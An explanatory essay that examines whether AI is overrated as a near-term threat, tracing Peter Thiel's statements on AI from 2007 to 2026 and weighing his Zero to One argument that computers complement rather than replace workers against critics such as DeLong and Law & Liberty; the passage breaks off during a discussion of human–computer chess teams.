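# Is AI overrated as a near-term threat? Peter Thiel's argument and the case against it

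## What does it mean to call AI overrated as a near-term threat?

Peter Thiel is an American investor who has argued, in several forms since 2014, that people overrate artificial intelligence (AI) as a near-term threat. He co-founded the online payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, which he still chairs, and made the first outside investment in Facebook, according to *Peter Thiel*, a biography on the website of his venture capital firm, Founders Fund. He also put money into AI early. In December 2010 Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, a new London laboratory aiming to build a general artificial intelligence, according to the newsletter publisher Blockworks. The firm still held more than a quarter of the shares when Google bought DeepMind for around $600 million in January 2014, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than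 DeepMind's cofounders*. When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit laboratory, it named Thiel among the donors who had together committed $1 billion. By 2007 he was also helping to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian charity that became one of the best-known sources of warnings about AI.

Thiel's gifts to MIRI suggest that he once took the danger seriously. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reports that in May 2007, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, he backed a $400,000 matching challenge for research into safe, stable, self-improving systems. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, puts his foundation's gifts at $1,627,000, not far below what his firm paid for its stake in DeepMind. The two ventures also drew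 on the same circle of people. Millicosm's *Book Review* of a history of DeepMind says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected smarter-than-human machines. MIRI now lists the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, which means it has given less than $500 in the last five years.

In a talk to the Oxford Union, transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), Thiel described how he and the institute drew apart. He said that around 2003 the people involved were hopeful about AI and meant to work hard at making it safe. By 2015 he felt that they no longer wanted to push the technology forward, and he took a despairing post that Yudkowsky published in 2022 as proof that they had come to oppose it.

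### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. OpenAI's founders used much the same standard in 2015 when they wrote of systems that would match human performance on virtually every intellectual task. Thiel's 2014 book, *Zero to One*, calls it strong AI. The economist Tyler Cowen told an audience at Google DeepMind in July 2026 that he doubted AGI was a well-defined concept, though he fully accepted that very powerful AI was real. *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026) describes machine ability as a continuum with no single point at which AGI arrives. If he is right, two people who give different dates for AGI may mean different points on that continuum.

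Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. It is the main concern of MIRI, which states in *Transparency and Financials* that its purpose is to ensure that smarter-than-human systems have a positive impact. Some writers expect superintelligence very soon after AGI, because a machine able to do AI research could improve itself. Others expect it to come slowly or not at all.

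Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Older texts, and Thiel himself, call such a system "friendly" AI. Thiel has been pessimistic about alignment. According to Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider*, he argued at a technology conference in November 2021 that human minds are a tiny subset of all possible minds, so a programmer searching that huge space is unlikely to find a superhuman mind that is also friendly. MIRI's researchers could have accepted most of that argument. Thiel's quarrel with them therefore has little to do with whether a superhuman AI would be safe.

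An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. It is usually also a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome so bad that it matters despite its low probability. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something like it will arrive. Timelines are more useful when they spread probabilities over years, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In an interview at the 2007 Singularity Summit, published as Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, Thiel doubted that anyone could supply such numbers, saying that one-time events do not lend themselves to probabilities. But he added that nobody could have put a number on a communist revolution in the early 20th century either, and that people would have done well to worry about one.

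### Four claims under one word

Calling a danger overrated means that somebody rates it too highly, and the claim's meaning depends on who that is. A questioner at one of Thiel's lectures asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk, his former colleague at PayPal. Thiel was less afraid, but he also described AI as probably the one area of technology that would worry him, according to the transcript in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, a forum post. He thus thought Musk overrated the danger, though in 2007 he had thought the general public underrated it, complaining to Reason that people had no imagination at all when it came to computers running the world.

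"Near-term" can also mean different lengths of time. On the forum post's reading, Musk expected trouble within five to seven years, whereas Thiel told Reason that he gave to causes with horizons of 20 to 40 years. Someone who expects AGI in 30 years would consider the threat overrated on Musk's timescale but well worth attention on Thiel's.

Even with the comparison and the period fixed, a person who calls AI overrated may be asserting any of four things:

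1. Timing: AGI is far off.
2. Size: AI's effects will be modest, no greater than those of earlier technologies such as the internet.
3. Comparison: other dangers are worse.
4. Priority: nothing need be done about AI's dangers now.

People often assert several of these claims together, and the claims can support each other. But none of them entails another, because someone could consistently hold any one of them and reject the other three.

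A researcher might doubt that AI is a near-term threat only because she thinks AGI is a hundred years away. She could still expect it to change human life more than anything before it, consider it the worst danger humanity will face, and want alignment work to begin now because the problem may take a century to solve. Thiel's answer in his lecture was close to this view. He thought AGI was unlikely to arrive soon, but he compared its arrival to aliens landing on Earth, and his foundation had already funded years of research on the problem.

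Someone could also hold the size claim alone, though only an unusual optimist would. An economist might expect AGI within five years but think that hospitals, courts and building sites will adopt it so slowly that it changes life about as much as the internet did. If he also thinks the world is otherwise fairly safe, he could still rank AI first among the few dangers he sees and want laws against AI-assisted fraud this year.

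A biologist might hold only the comparison claim. She expects AGI within a decade, believes it will transform the economy and wants compulsory safety tests now, but she fears an engineered pandemic more than AI.

The remaining engineer accepts only the priority claim. He believes that AGI is close, that its effects will be enormous and that no danger is greater, but he opposes every proposed measure because he thinks each would hand the technology to less careful builders. Thiel used this reasoning in 2007 against Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had urged humanity to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel told Reason magazine that if virtuous people gave these technologies up, evil people would develop them. His argument does not depend on AI being distant or weak. If anything, it gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, because who builds it matters more.

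Real positions often mix the four claims, and some show that the claims need more precise definitions. In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski said that machine intelligence would profoundly affect the world and change how the economy works, but he spent the talk arguing against the fear that a superintelligent machine would take over. He rejects the size claim if "effects" means economic change and accepts it if "effects" means catastrophe. Thiel made a related distinction in his lecture answer, where he said that people always treat AGI as an economic question about jobs when it is much more of a political one. Two sides therefore can't settle a dispute about the size of AI's effects until they say which effects they mean.

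The worse danger in the comparison claim may itself involve AI. At the 2021 conference, Thiel thought people worried too much about AGI and too little about simpler AI that governments and companies use to watch everyone. He has also treated a shortage of technology as a danger, and a listing for one of his interviews, PodRocket's *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel*, summarises his warning that a lack of progress could end in catastrophe. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary on a forum for effective altruism (the movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning), reports that he sees AI as the only promising way out of stagnation. On that view, the comparison claim is a reason to build AI faster as well as to worry about it less.

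The priority claim that "nothing need be done" covers both research and restriction. In 2007 Thiel supported research but opposed restriction. He was funding work on safe AI while telling Reason that free countries should press the accelerator harder. If the claim applied to research as well, his own donations would have been unwarranted.

Thiel has held versions of all four claims, though not all at the same time. On timing, he wrote in 2014 that being replaced by computers was a worry for the 22nd century. On size, he has since judged AI a large but ordinary technology, comparable to the internet. On comparison, he ranked AI surveillance as a greater danger than AGI in 2021, and he now considers the political response to AI more dangerous than AI itself. On priority, he opposes AI regulation, which he treats as a step towards a single world government, according to Tuddenham (2026), in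 *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*.

### What would count as evidence

The claims are separate, so evidence against one may not weaken the others. The timing claim is the easiest to test because it makes a prediction that can fail on a particular day. Until then, the evidence consists of forecasts, especially from people whose earlier forecasts came true, and measured progress in what AI systems can do. Such progress has misled people before. OpenAI's founders recalled in 2015 that early researchers expected a chess-playing machine to teach them how to build human-level intelligence, but it only gave them a way to search through a huge number of moves. Solving a problem is therefore stronger evidence that advanced AI is near when the same system also solves other kinds of problems, and stronger still when it can do AI research, because that could speed up later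 advances. Obstacles to progress are evidence that advanced AI is further away. In 2007, Thiel told Reason that an end to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, might delay the hopes for AI by centuries.

To judge the size of AI's effects, one would naturally look at output per worker, wages, the number of jobs AI takes over entirely and the speed of scientific discovery, and compare them with what electricity or the internet had done at the same age. The choice of comparison matters as much as the measurements. The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* notes that Thiel has argued publicly since 2011 that technological growth has been slow since the 1970s. The internet arrived during those slow decades, so when he puts AI on the internet's scale, he is giving it less credit than most people would assume. Figures on today's AI can show that its effects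 are modest so far, but extending that conclusion to AGI requires a further argument that a machine able to do nearly all intellectual work would still behave like other tools.

To call AI overrated is to compare it with other dangers, which requires evidence about at least two, and people who make the claim often supply it for only one. The harms AI has already done and the accidents it has nearly caused are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody would survive an extinction to record it. A danger with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people carries an expected loss of 80 million lives, more than most wars, and would be compatible with a century of mild accidents. Theory can sometimes fill the gap. Cegłowski recalls that before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists worked out whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and that they could trust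 their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has laws of that kind for superintelligence, so estimates of the risk rest on judgement, and judgements differ. In 2023 more than a hundred AI experts signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in full by the politician Charlie Angus in *Peter Thiel Meets the Antichrist* (2026), that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories compared AI with other dangers and took a position on its priority, but did not say when the danger might arrive. An oppressive world government, the danger Thiel puts ahead of AI, needs the same scrutiny, with some estimate of how likely it is and how much AI regulation would add to the likelihood.

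The priority claim depends on how long protective measures take to develop, whether they work and what they cost. A distant date for AGI justifies delaying preparations only if they would take less time than remains. In 2007 Thiel himself treated a long horizon as a reason to give. He looked for problems that were too long-term for companies and too unconventional for governments, because he thought they were short of money, and he told Reason that the Singularity Institute was a great example. Restricting AI development raises different factual questions. Tuddenham reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call. In 2007 Thiel argued that giving up dangerous technologies could succeed only under a totalitarian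 world-state, because someone elsewhere, perhaps the Chinese military, would otherwise carry on. Whether this objection applies to a slowdown depends on how many developers would have to take part and whether they could check one another's conduct without such a state.

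## What has Peter Thiel said about AI, from 2012 to 2026?

Thiel has spoken about AI far more often than he has written about it. Some of his appearances have full transcripts, but for others there is only a reporter's account or a student's notes. The table lists his main statements in order, and the third column shows which of the four claims (timing, size, comparison or priority) each one supports.

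| Date | Setting | Claims supported | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2012 | Class at Stanford University | None directly | A student's notes |
| 2014 | *Zero to One* | Timing, priority | His own book |
| About 2014 | Answer after a lecture | Timing | Transcript of the answer |
| November 2021 | COSM technology conference | Comparison | Report with quotations |
| January 2023 | Oxford Union | Priority (against slowing down) | Transcript of one passage |
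| February 2024 | Interview with Tyler Cowen | Comparison, priority | Full transcript |
| August 2024 | Joe Rogan's podcast | Comparison | Transcript of the passages on AI |
| June 2025 | Interview with Ross Douthat | Size | Published interview |
| December 2025 | Interview with *The Spectator* | Size | Edited transcript |
| June 2026 | Aspen Ideas Festival | Priority | Reporters' notes |
| September 2026 | Interview with Mathias Döpfner | Possibly a retreat on size | Second-hand summary |
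| September and October 2026 | Lectures in Nashville | Comparison, priority | Press quotations from recordings |

### A distant danger, 2012 to 2014

In spring 2012 Thiel taught a course on startups at Stanford, and its seventeenth class was about AI. A student, Blake Masters, published notes on it, so the ideas are Thiel's but much of the wording is Masters's. Thiel described human minds as a small part of the minds that evolution could produce, and those as a small part of the minds that somebody could build. In 2021 he used the same picture to argue that a friendly superhuman AI was unlikely.

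In 2012 Thiel asked people who were trying to build AGI whether they thought it would turn out safely. Scott Brown, a founder of the startup Vicarious, thought it would if researchers handled their work with the care they would give to bombs or super-viruses. Brown expected big gains in a few areas, each followed by a period in which society adjusted, rather than a sudden takeover. Thiel had invested in Vicarious, so he was backing both an attempt to build AGI and MIRI's work on its dangers before he told readers that AGI was remote.

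In a chapter of *Zero to One*, which he and Masters developed from the course, Thiel wrote that replacement by computers was "a worry for the 22nd century" and that vague fears about the far future should not keep people from making definite plans now. The forecast was bold, since the 22nd century was then more than 85 years away, and the advice made it a claim about priorities as well as timing. Most of the chapter is about complementarity, in which a tool makes a worker's work more valuable without replacing it. Thiel expected computers to complement people in this way for decades.

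His answer to the question about Elon Musk, from about the same time, was more cautious. In the transcript in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, he called AGI "unlikely to happen any time soon", which is a much weaker claim than saying it will arrive in the next century. He classed it with "tail risk things" and added that nobody had a clue how to make it friendly. A commenter on the forum objected that people who answer this way conflate how dangerous AGI is with how soon it will come. Thiel did state the two separately, but he based how much to worry on how far away he thought AGI was, and that step needs its own argument.

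### Surveillance first, 2021

Seven years later, at the COSM conference in November 2021, Thiel no longer gave even a rough date for superhuman AI. He ranked AI surveillance above AGI as a danger and said that knowing whether superhuman AI would ever arrive was "above my pay grade", as Mind Matters reported. He was surer that such a machine would be unfriendly, and he drew a comparison with cosmology. Some physicists think the constants of nature look finely adjusted to allow life. However unlikely that adjustment was, it has already happened, and people exist. A friendly AGI would need similar luck, but "the fine tuning is in the future", so nobody can take comfort from having survived it. He thought the odds were "massively against us".

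Mind Matters went further than Thiel, who had refused to guess, by headlining another report of the same talk with the claim that AGI "isn't happening". It also suggested that Thiel was not betting on superhuman AI, although his fund had owned a large part of DeepMind and he had joined the pledge that launched OpenAI. Thiel's quoted remarks make a comparison, and he had become less certain about timing, but someone who read only the headline would think he had made a claim about timing.

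Thiel had talked for twenty years to people who wanted superhuman AI. At COSM, he also said that "they don't actually want any of this stuff to happen anymore".

### The opponents of AI become the danger, 2023 and 2024

Thiel developed that remark into a theme of his speech to the Oxford Union in January 2023. He said the movement around MIRI had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". Transhumanists hope to improve human beings through technology, and the Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In the passage that New Savanna transcribed, he gave no date for AGI and did not argue that it would be harmless. He read out Yudkowsky's post predicting failure on alignment and attacked its resignation, especially the admission that people would not "try very hard". Yet Thiel's own estimate at COSM had been nearly as bleak. Judging by these two speeches, he and Yudkowsky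 disagreed more about how to respond than about the odds.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks before the Oxford speech. The chatbot made the public familiar with large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. In February 2024 Thiel discussed them with Tyler Cowen before an audience in Miami. The transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024), is the fullest first-hand source for his view of AI after ChatGPT. Two of his remarks count against the size claim. He called LLMs "a big breakthrough" and spoke of AI as being as big a technology "as you and I think it is".

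Cowen asked whether people who live by words, such as writers and pundits, would lose their influence. Thiel expected AI to be "much worse for the math people than the word people". People had told him that within three to five years AI models would solve every problem in the US Math Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students, and he built an argument on that forecast. He thought society had come to use mathematics as a test for everything, so that medical schools weed out applicants through physics and calculus even though neither shows who will be good with a scalpel. As a strong young chess player, he had wanted to test everyone on chess, until computers undermined that idea in 1997. He expected the same to happen to mathematics and thought the change overdue.

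Fortune's *Peter Thiel previously warned AI is a bigger threat to tech roles* (February 2026) presented the remark as a warning that AI threatens technical jobs more than creative ones. Fortune made clear that the interview was two years old. But Thiel had contrasted mathematical ability with verbal ability, which is a different division, since many technical jobs depend heavily on words.

He was less willing to predict what AI would do to other workers. When Cowen asked about gardeners and carpenters, Thiel said he wanted people to study how much AI would raise output and inequality, whether it would concentrate power, and how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. AI's returns to scale made him uneasy because they favoured a few large companies in one place. He recalled saying five or six years earlier that if cryptocurrency is libertarian, one might as well call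 AI communist. He also feared that China might invade Taiwan sooner if it could not keep up in AI. He was still more interested in politics than in jobs, as he had been when he compared AGI to an alien landing.

In this talk, Thiel made his plainest comparison between the danger of AI and the danger of stopping it. An audience member asked when humans would destroy themselves and whether AI would do it. Thiel refused to give a date or a probability, as he had in 2007, and said he was "much more worried about the humans trying to stop the AI". He reasoned that anything powerful enough to stop AI would probably be powerful enough to destroy the world. Earlier in the evening he had been more measured, saying that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously". He had asked only that people add a totalitarian world government to the usual list of existential risks, calling it "at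 least as scary as the others". During the conversation, he thus went from treating AI's opponents as a danger comparable to AI to treating them as a much greater one.

Another questioner suggested that technology might leave many people with nothing useful to do. Thiel granted that AI might be "more a game of substitution" than earlier machines, but said he would still favour it because he thought a society without new technology was headed for something bad. In *Zero to One* he had told readers that computers would mostly help workers. By 2024 he supported AI even if it replaced them, so evidence about lost jobs is less likely to change his mind.

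He made larger concessions on Joe Rogan's podcast that August, in passages transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). Rogan imagined people merging with a superior digital life form or being replaced by it. Thiel thought it more plausible that companies would promise something like that, cut corners and let it go badly wrong. He suggested odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the bad outcome, then withdrew the figure. He acknowledged that effective altruists made the same argument, but he disagreed with their remedy of global compute governance, or worldwide control of the computing power that AI needs, which he said "sounds even worse".

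Thiel also expected the people who want to restrain AI to succeed. "I think this time around they are winning the arguments", he told Rogan, and he predicted that governments would regulate or outlaw AI as they had other kinds of innovation. In his account, regulators had left computers alone for fifty years because what happened on a screen mostly stayed there. He expected AI to affect the physical world, so people would come to fear it as they fear dangerous medicines, and regulators would slow it down as they had slowed drug development. This political forecast helps to explain why his attention moved from AI itself to those seeking to restrain it.

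Thiel also voiced worries about AI. He said the military race with China was pushing armies to put AI on drones, because an enemy can jam the link to a human pilot, and he saw no "good endgame" in it. He said he would probably want to become a Luddite too if the best story Silicon Valley could tell was that people were going to the glue factory like old horses. He also allowed that fifty years of slow technological progress might have saved the world from blowing itself up. According to the summary of an interview he gave to the Hoover Institution two months later (2024), he argued that AI and nuclear weapons both have apocalyptic potential and deserve to be taken seriously.

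### An ordinary large technology, 2025

In June 2025 Ross Douthat, a columnist at the *New York Times*, asked Thiel how big AI was. Thiel's provisional guess was that it was roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, more than nothing but less than a complete transformation of society. He was unsure it would be enough to end the stagnation he had long complained of. This is still his clearest statement of how big he thinks AI is. It is somewhat more modest than the "big breakthrough" he described the year before, though a breakthrough can be no larger than the internet.

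In December he gave a fuller account to three young editors, published as The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025). He said he had been allergic to the term, which he called "a horrible buzzword". He said a 2016 report by the Obama administration would read the same if "AI" were replaced with "computers" throughout. He also described how the term's meaning had shifted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in 2014 to mean machines far smarter than people, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee used it a few years later to mean unglamorous software that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Then in 2022 LLMs arrived that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince a judge in a written conversation that it is a person. Thiel said people had thought of AI in those terms for 70 years but had forgotten about the test in the decade before a machine passed it.

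Thiel had made his 22nd-century prediction during that same decade of forgetting, and he was now describing a milestone that many people had once treated as the arrival of AI. Passing the Turing test is different from replacing people at work, so the event did not refute his prediction. But he did not repeat the prediction, withdraw it or give a new date, either here or in the Miami interview.

Thiel revised his view of how AI would affect workers. He told the editors that AI was "probably more of a substitute than a complement", and that many people would feel others were gaining at their expense. He thought a few companies might capture much of the return. He still wanted the United States to embrace AI because he saw no other source of growth, and he thought turning it down would mean being "out of our minds". However, he did not think the growth would be enough to close the American budget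 deficit. Asked whether AI was a bubble, he guessed that the boom would continue, and warned that if it did, it might push up interest rates and electricity prices. His answers imply that he expected AI to have large economic effects, with winners and losers. The interviewers did not ask about catastrophe, so the interview gives little evidence of his views on it.

### Against any pause, 2026

By then Thiel was giving most of his public attention to the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christian tradition expects before the end of the world, and whom he associates with a world government that halts technology. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, and audio leaked to the press the next month, according to Fortune (2026). He took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March, and by July he had co-written two essays on the theme for the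 religious magazine *First Things*. The lectures covered AI regulation from the start. He had already told Cowen in 2024 that a modern Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon.

On 30 June 2026, Thiel spoke at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, on a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Reporters could take notes, but there was no official recording. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that he accused Pope Leo XIV, who had called for AI regulation, of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". The article's headline describes the pope as "working for the Chinese Communists", which is a graver charge because it omits "inadvertently". Thiel had earlier suggested in Miami that effective altruists were doing what the Chinese Communist Party wanted by trying to stop LLMs. Yet he had also told Rogan that the Party might restrain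 its own AI for fear of losing control. If it did, an American slowdown would give China less of an advantage than his accusation implies.

Berlin is the hardest stop to document. On 24 September Thiel received the Axel Springer Award there from Mathias Döpfner, who runs the German media company Axel Springer. Grimberg (2026), in *Deutschland, ein Springer-Märchen*, describes a film shown that evening which listed AI among the fields Thiel had entered years before anyone else cared. That description fits his 2010 investment in DeepMind, but not the allergy he had just confessed to. In an interview with Döpfner the same month, he reportedly said that he had changed his mind "to some extent" about stagnation. The phrase comes from a summary, and without his full answer we can't tell how much his view had changed or whether AI was the reason.

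If the summary is right, this would be a notable change. In an interview with The Harvard Salient the same year, Thiel still defended his stagnation thesis. He said people now use "technology" to mean computers, which he took as a sign of how narrow technology had become. He also spoke of an "AI revolution" and found it shocking how little the universities had contributed to it. But he cited it as evidence that private companies could still innovate, not as the end of the slowdown.

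Thiel still opposed restrictions on AI in 2026. Seyfferth (2026), in *Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab*, an article of 3 October, quotes him rejecting any pause in AI development and demanding that people step on the accelerator as hard as possible. The quotation is in German and may be a translation, but he used the same image with Reason in 2007. His dislike of restraint therefore predates his 2014 forecast and outlasted his confidence in it. Seyfferth also reports that Thiel sees no monopoly among AI suppliers. This does not necessarily contradict the worries about concentration he voiced in 2024 and 2025, since a few firms can dominate a market without any one of them controlling it.

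The Nashville lectures followed on four Monday evenings from 28 September. The organisers barred journalists, pens and notebooks, according to Motycka in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*, but the *Nashville Scene* had several recordings and transcripts within an hour of the first lecture. *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, also by Motycka, puts the length of the series at about six hours. The best-known lines on AI come from recordings of the first two evenings that Politico obtained. They are Thiel's own words, but an editor chose them, and a handful of sentences is a small sample of six hours of talk.

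In those sentences Thiel spoke mainly about motives. He said that Barack Obama and the pope knew AI was unpopular and wanted to benefit from that. He also said that the Democrats had no ideas, "but they can at least oppose AI". Tuddenham notes that Obama had asked his party for a clear plan and a public conversation about AI policy, which is different from opposing the technology. Thiel also told the audience that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". He had spoken at the movement's first summit in 2013.

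## Why did Thiel expect human-level AI to be far off?

Thiel and Masters's *Zero to One* (2014) has one chapter on AI, "Man and Machine", and most of it is advice about what kind of company to start. Thiel noticed that futurists, who hoped computers would take over human work, and Luddites, who dreaded it, both assumed that better computers must replace workers. He thought they were wrong, and his forecast about AI seems to rest on his reasons for thinking so. Put in order, the argument runs:

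1. People and computers are good at fundamentally different things.
2. Parties with different strengths gain more by dividing the work than by competing for it.
3. Computers do not compete with people for resources either, since all they need is a little electricity.
4. So for decades to come, computers will make workers more valuable and will not replace them.
5. Strong AI may be an unanswerable mystery, and even if it is possible it will not come soon.
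6. Vague fears about the far future should not hold up definite plans.
7. So people should build computers that help workers, and leave strong AI to the 22nd century.

Thiel argues at length that computers complement workers, but he spends only one sentence saying that strong AI is far off and gives no separate reason for it. His reason was probably the difference he saw between people and computers. If they differ in kind, making computers more powerful improves them as tools without bringing them closer to being people.

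Thiel held to the forecast in February 2015, when he told a conference in New York that robots taking middle-class jobs "might happen in 100 years, maybe never", according to CNNMoney's *Peter Thiel: Robots don't threaten middle class jobs* (2015). He blamed globalisation for the pressure on those jobs.

### Are people and computers different in kind?

Thiel argued that people can form plans and make decisions in complicated situations but cope badly with huge amounts of data, while computers are the opposite. His main example was a Google experiment in which a supercomputer with 16,000 processors scanned 10 million YouTube images and learned to identify a cat with 75% accuracy. An average four-year-old can do this flawlessly, yet a cheap laptop beats the best mathematicians at some tasks. He concluded that people and computers are "categorically different".

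The experiment was a harder test than his comparison suggests. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a neural network could form a concept from unlabelled pictures. They trained it for three days on single frames from 10 million videos, then checked whether any one of its artificial neurons responded more to cat faces than to other pictures. The best neuron sorted the test pictures with 74.8% accuracy. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%, so the neuron had learned something, but not much. A four-year-old has heard the word "cat" many times, whereas the experiment did not measure how well a computer could recognise cats once somebody had taught it to.

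A better measure appeared within months of the book's publication. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, trained networks on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and tested them on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The system made five guesses per picture, and all five were wrong 4.94% of the time, against 5.1% for a trained person on a sample of the same test. It was good at telling apart breeds of dog, which most people can't do, and bad at pictures that depend on context, missing 49% of the letter openers. The researchers warned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

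Thiel had used image recognition as an example of something even a supercomputer could not do, but by February 2015 a computer had matched a person on a demanding version of the task. He could fairly have replied that the computer still made different kinds of errors than people do. The two tests also differ too much for their scores to be compared directly.

A machine can work differently from a person and still match their abilities and take their job. In a Stanford talk quoted in Afflictor's *In Reality The Move Was Caused By A Bug*, Thiel said that nobody had modelled chess computers on the human brain and that they "play differently and better than humans". He expected most early AI to be non-human in the same way.

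### Does a difference in ability protect jobs?

Thiel's argument that different strengths lead to cooperation comes from the economist David Ricardo's theory of trade. The theory holds even when one side is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an analyst can review ten payments or write one report, while a computer can review 1,000 payments or write 20 reports. In the time each takes to write one report, the computer could review 50 payments, but the analyst could review only ten. If computer time is scarce, the firm gets most done by giving the reviews to the computer and the reports to the analyst.

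The theory implies that the analyst will still have useful work to do, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If the firm can rent as many computers as it likes for $2 an hour each, a computer-written report costs it ten cents. An analyst who writes one report an hour therefore can't charge more than ten cents an hour.

Thiel supported this step of his argument with three business cases. In mid-2000 PayPal was losing more than $10 million a month to credit card fraud, and no team of people could check hundreds or thousands of payments a minute. Its engineers wrote software to find and cancel fraudulent payments, but the thieves changed tactics within an hour or two. So they had the software flag suspicious payments for human analysts to judge. PayPal made its first quarterly profit in early 2002, which Thiel credits to this hybrid system. Palantir, founded in 2004, divided the work the same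 way for terrorism and financial crime. Its software searches phone records or bank accounts and passes suspicious activity to a trained analyst. The third case was LinkedIn, which gave recruiters a powerful search tool and did not try to automate recruiting.

These cases show that complementarity could make money, but Thiel chose them as examples of success. Early in the chapter, he mentions that self-driving cars might threaten millions of chauffeurs and cab drivers, but he never returns to the subject.

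*The Insights and Fancies of a Billionaire Entrepreneur*, a review in Law & Liberty, called Thiel "too sanguine" and pointed out that self-driving cars would not complement the almost three million people who worked in transportation. New jobs would appear, but retraining and moving would cost the displaced workers a lot. The review added that there is no logical guarantee that everyone will have a job they can do better than a machine. Hundreds of thousands of horses were working at the start of the 20th century, but few are now, because the work they can still do, such as pulling carts, seldom pays for their feed.

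The economist J. Bradford DeLong disputed the link between productivity and pay in the World Economic Forum's *Will robots make our lives better or worse?* (2014). In his round-number version of the PayPal story, a computer clears all but a thousand of a million payments and one worker checks the rest, so together they do what once took a thousand workers. That worker is very productive but need not be well paid. Water is essential but cheap because its price depends on the value of the last drop, not the value of the whole supply. Similarly, wages depend on what workers could earn elsewhere. Factory workers in 1840s Manchester had the highest labour productivity the world had seen, but their employers only had to pay more than the workers could earn in Ireland's potato fields.

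DeLong granted that later, between about 1850 and 1970, machines took over heavy and repetitive work but created more jobs in minding machines than they destroyed. He thought the same might happen when computers took over routine brainwork, but that this was far from certain. His thousand replaced workers are hypothetical, though. By Thiel's account, PayPal could never have hired enough people to do the checking, so the software replaced hardly anyone. PayPal therefore illustrates complementarity well but is a poor guide to how computers will affect jobs that people already do, such as driving.

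Thiel himself had seen a limit to the trade argument. *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel's CS183* (Masters, 2012) records him asking what would happen if AI could do 3,000 times what humans can in every task. People don't trade with monkeys or mice, so such an AI might not trade with people. In Ricardo's terms, if the AI's lead were exactly the same in every task, neither side would gain from trade. Thiel allowed that in extreme cases the Luddites might have a point. The book confines that danger to strong AI and says that computers will remain complements as they become "more and more powerful", but it does not say at what point a powerful computer would stop being a complement.

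### Do computers compete for resources?

Thiel thought foreign workers competed with Americans both for jobs and as consumers. American drivers, for example, had to pay more for petrol once millions of Chinese motorists wanted it. He argued that computers want nothing. He repeated the point in a September 2014 *Financial Times* article, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), writing that "Computers do not eat". In another line from the article, quoted by Pragcap, he called the growing demand for finite resources the great long-term threat from globalisation. He saw new technology as the remedy, so he had a strong reason to believe that it would not add to the demand.

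However, the power computers need is "nominal" only while there are few of them or they do little. In December 2025 Thiel himself warned that the AI boom might push up electricity prices and interest rates. A family that pays more for power because of demand from data centres is in the same position as the American drivers he describes.

Computers also have owners, who do compete with workers for resources. If a firm replaces a worker with software, the saved wages go to somebody who can spend them on land, houses or anything else the worker wanted. DeLong's notes for a television interview, published as Equitable Growth's *Talking Points*, list three ways a person could earn money in a heavily automated economy: owning the machines, having original and useful thoughts, or providing personal services to the machines' owners. Someone with neither capital nor original ideas would depend on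 those owners for an income while competing with them for resources.

### How chess went from partnership to automation

In Thiel's 2012 class, Bob McGrew, then director of engineering at Palantir, used chess to defend the idea that computers complement people. IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But McGrew said that decent players with computers could beat both people and computers playing alone. He argued that if partnership was best even in chess, it would surely work in other fields, such as data analysis.

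Thiel had evidence from chess. According to *Modeling the Centaur*, teams of people and computers outperformed the best humans and the best machines in a series of "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The programs were already superhuman, but players reported that they still did some things better. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* explains that players could rule out whole sets of moves so that the program did not waste time on them, or compare several programs and examine the positions where the programs disagreed.

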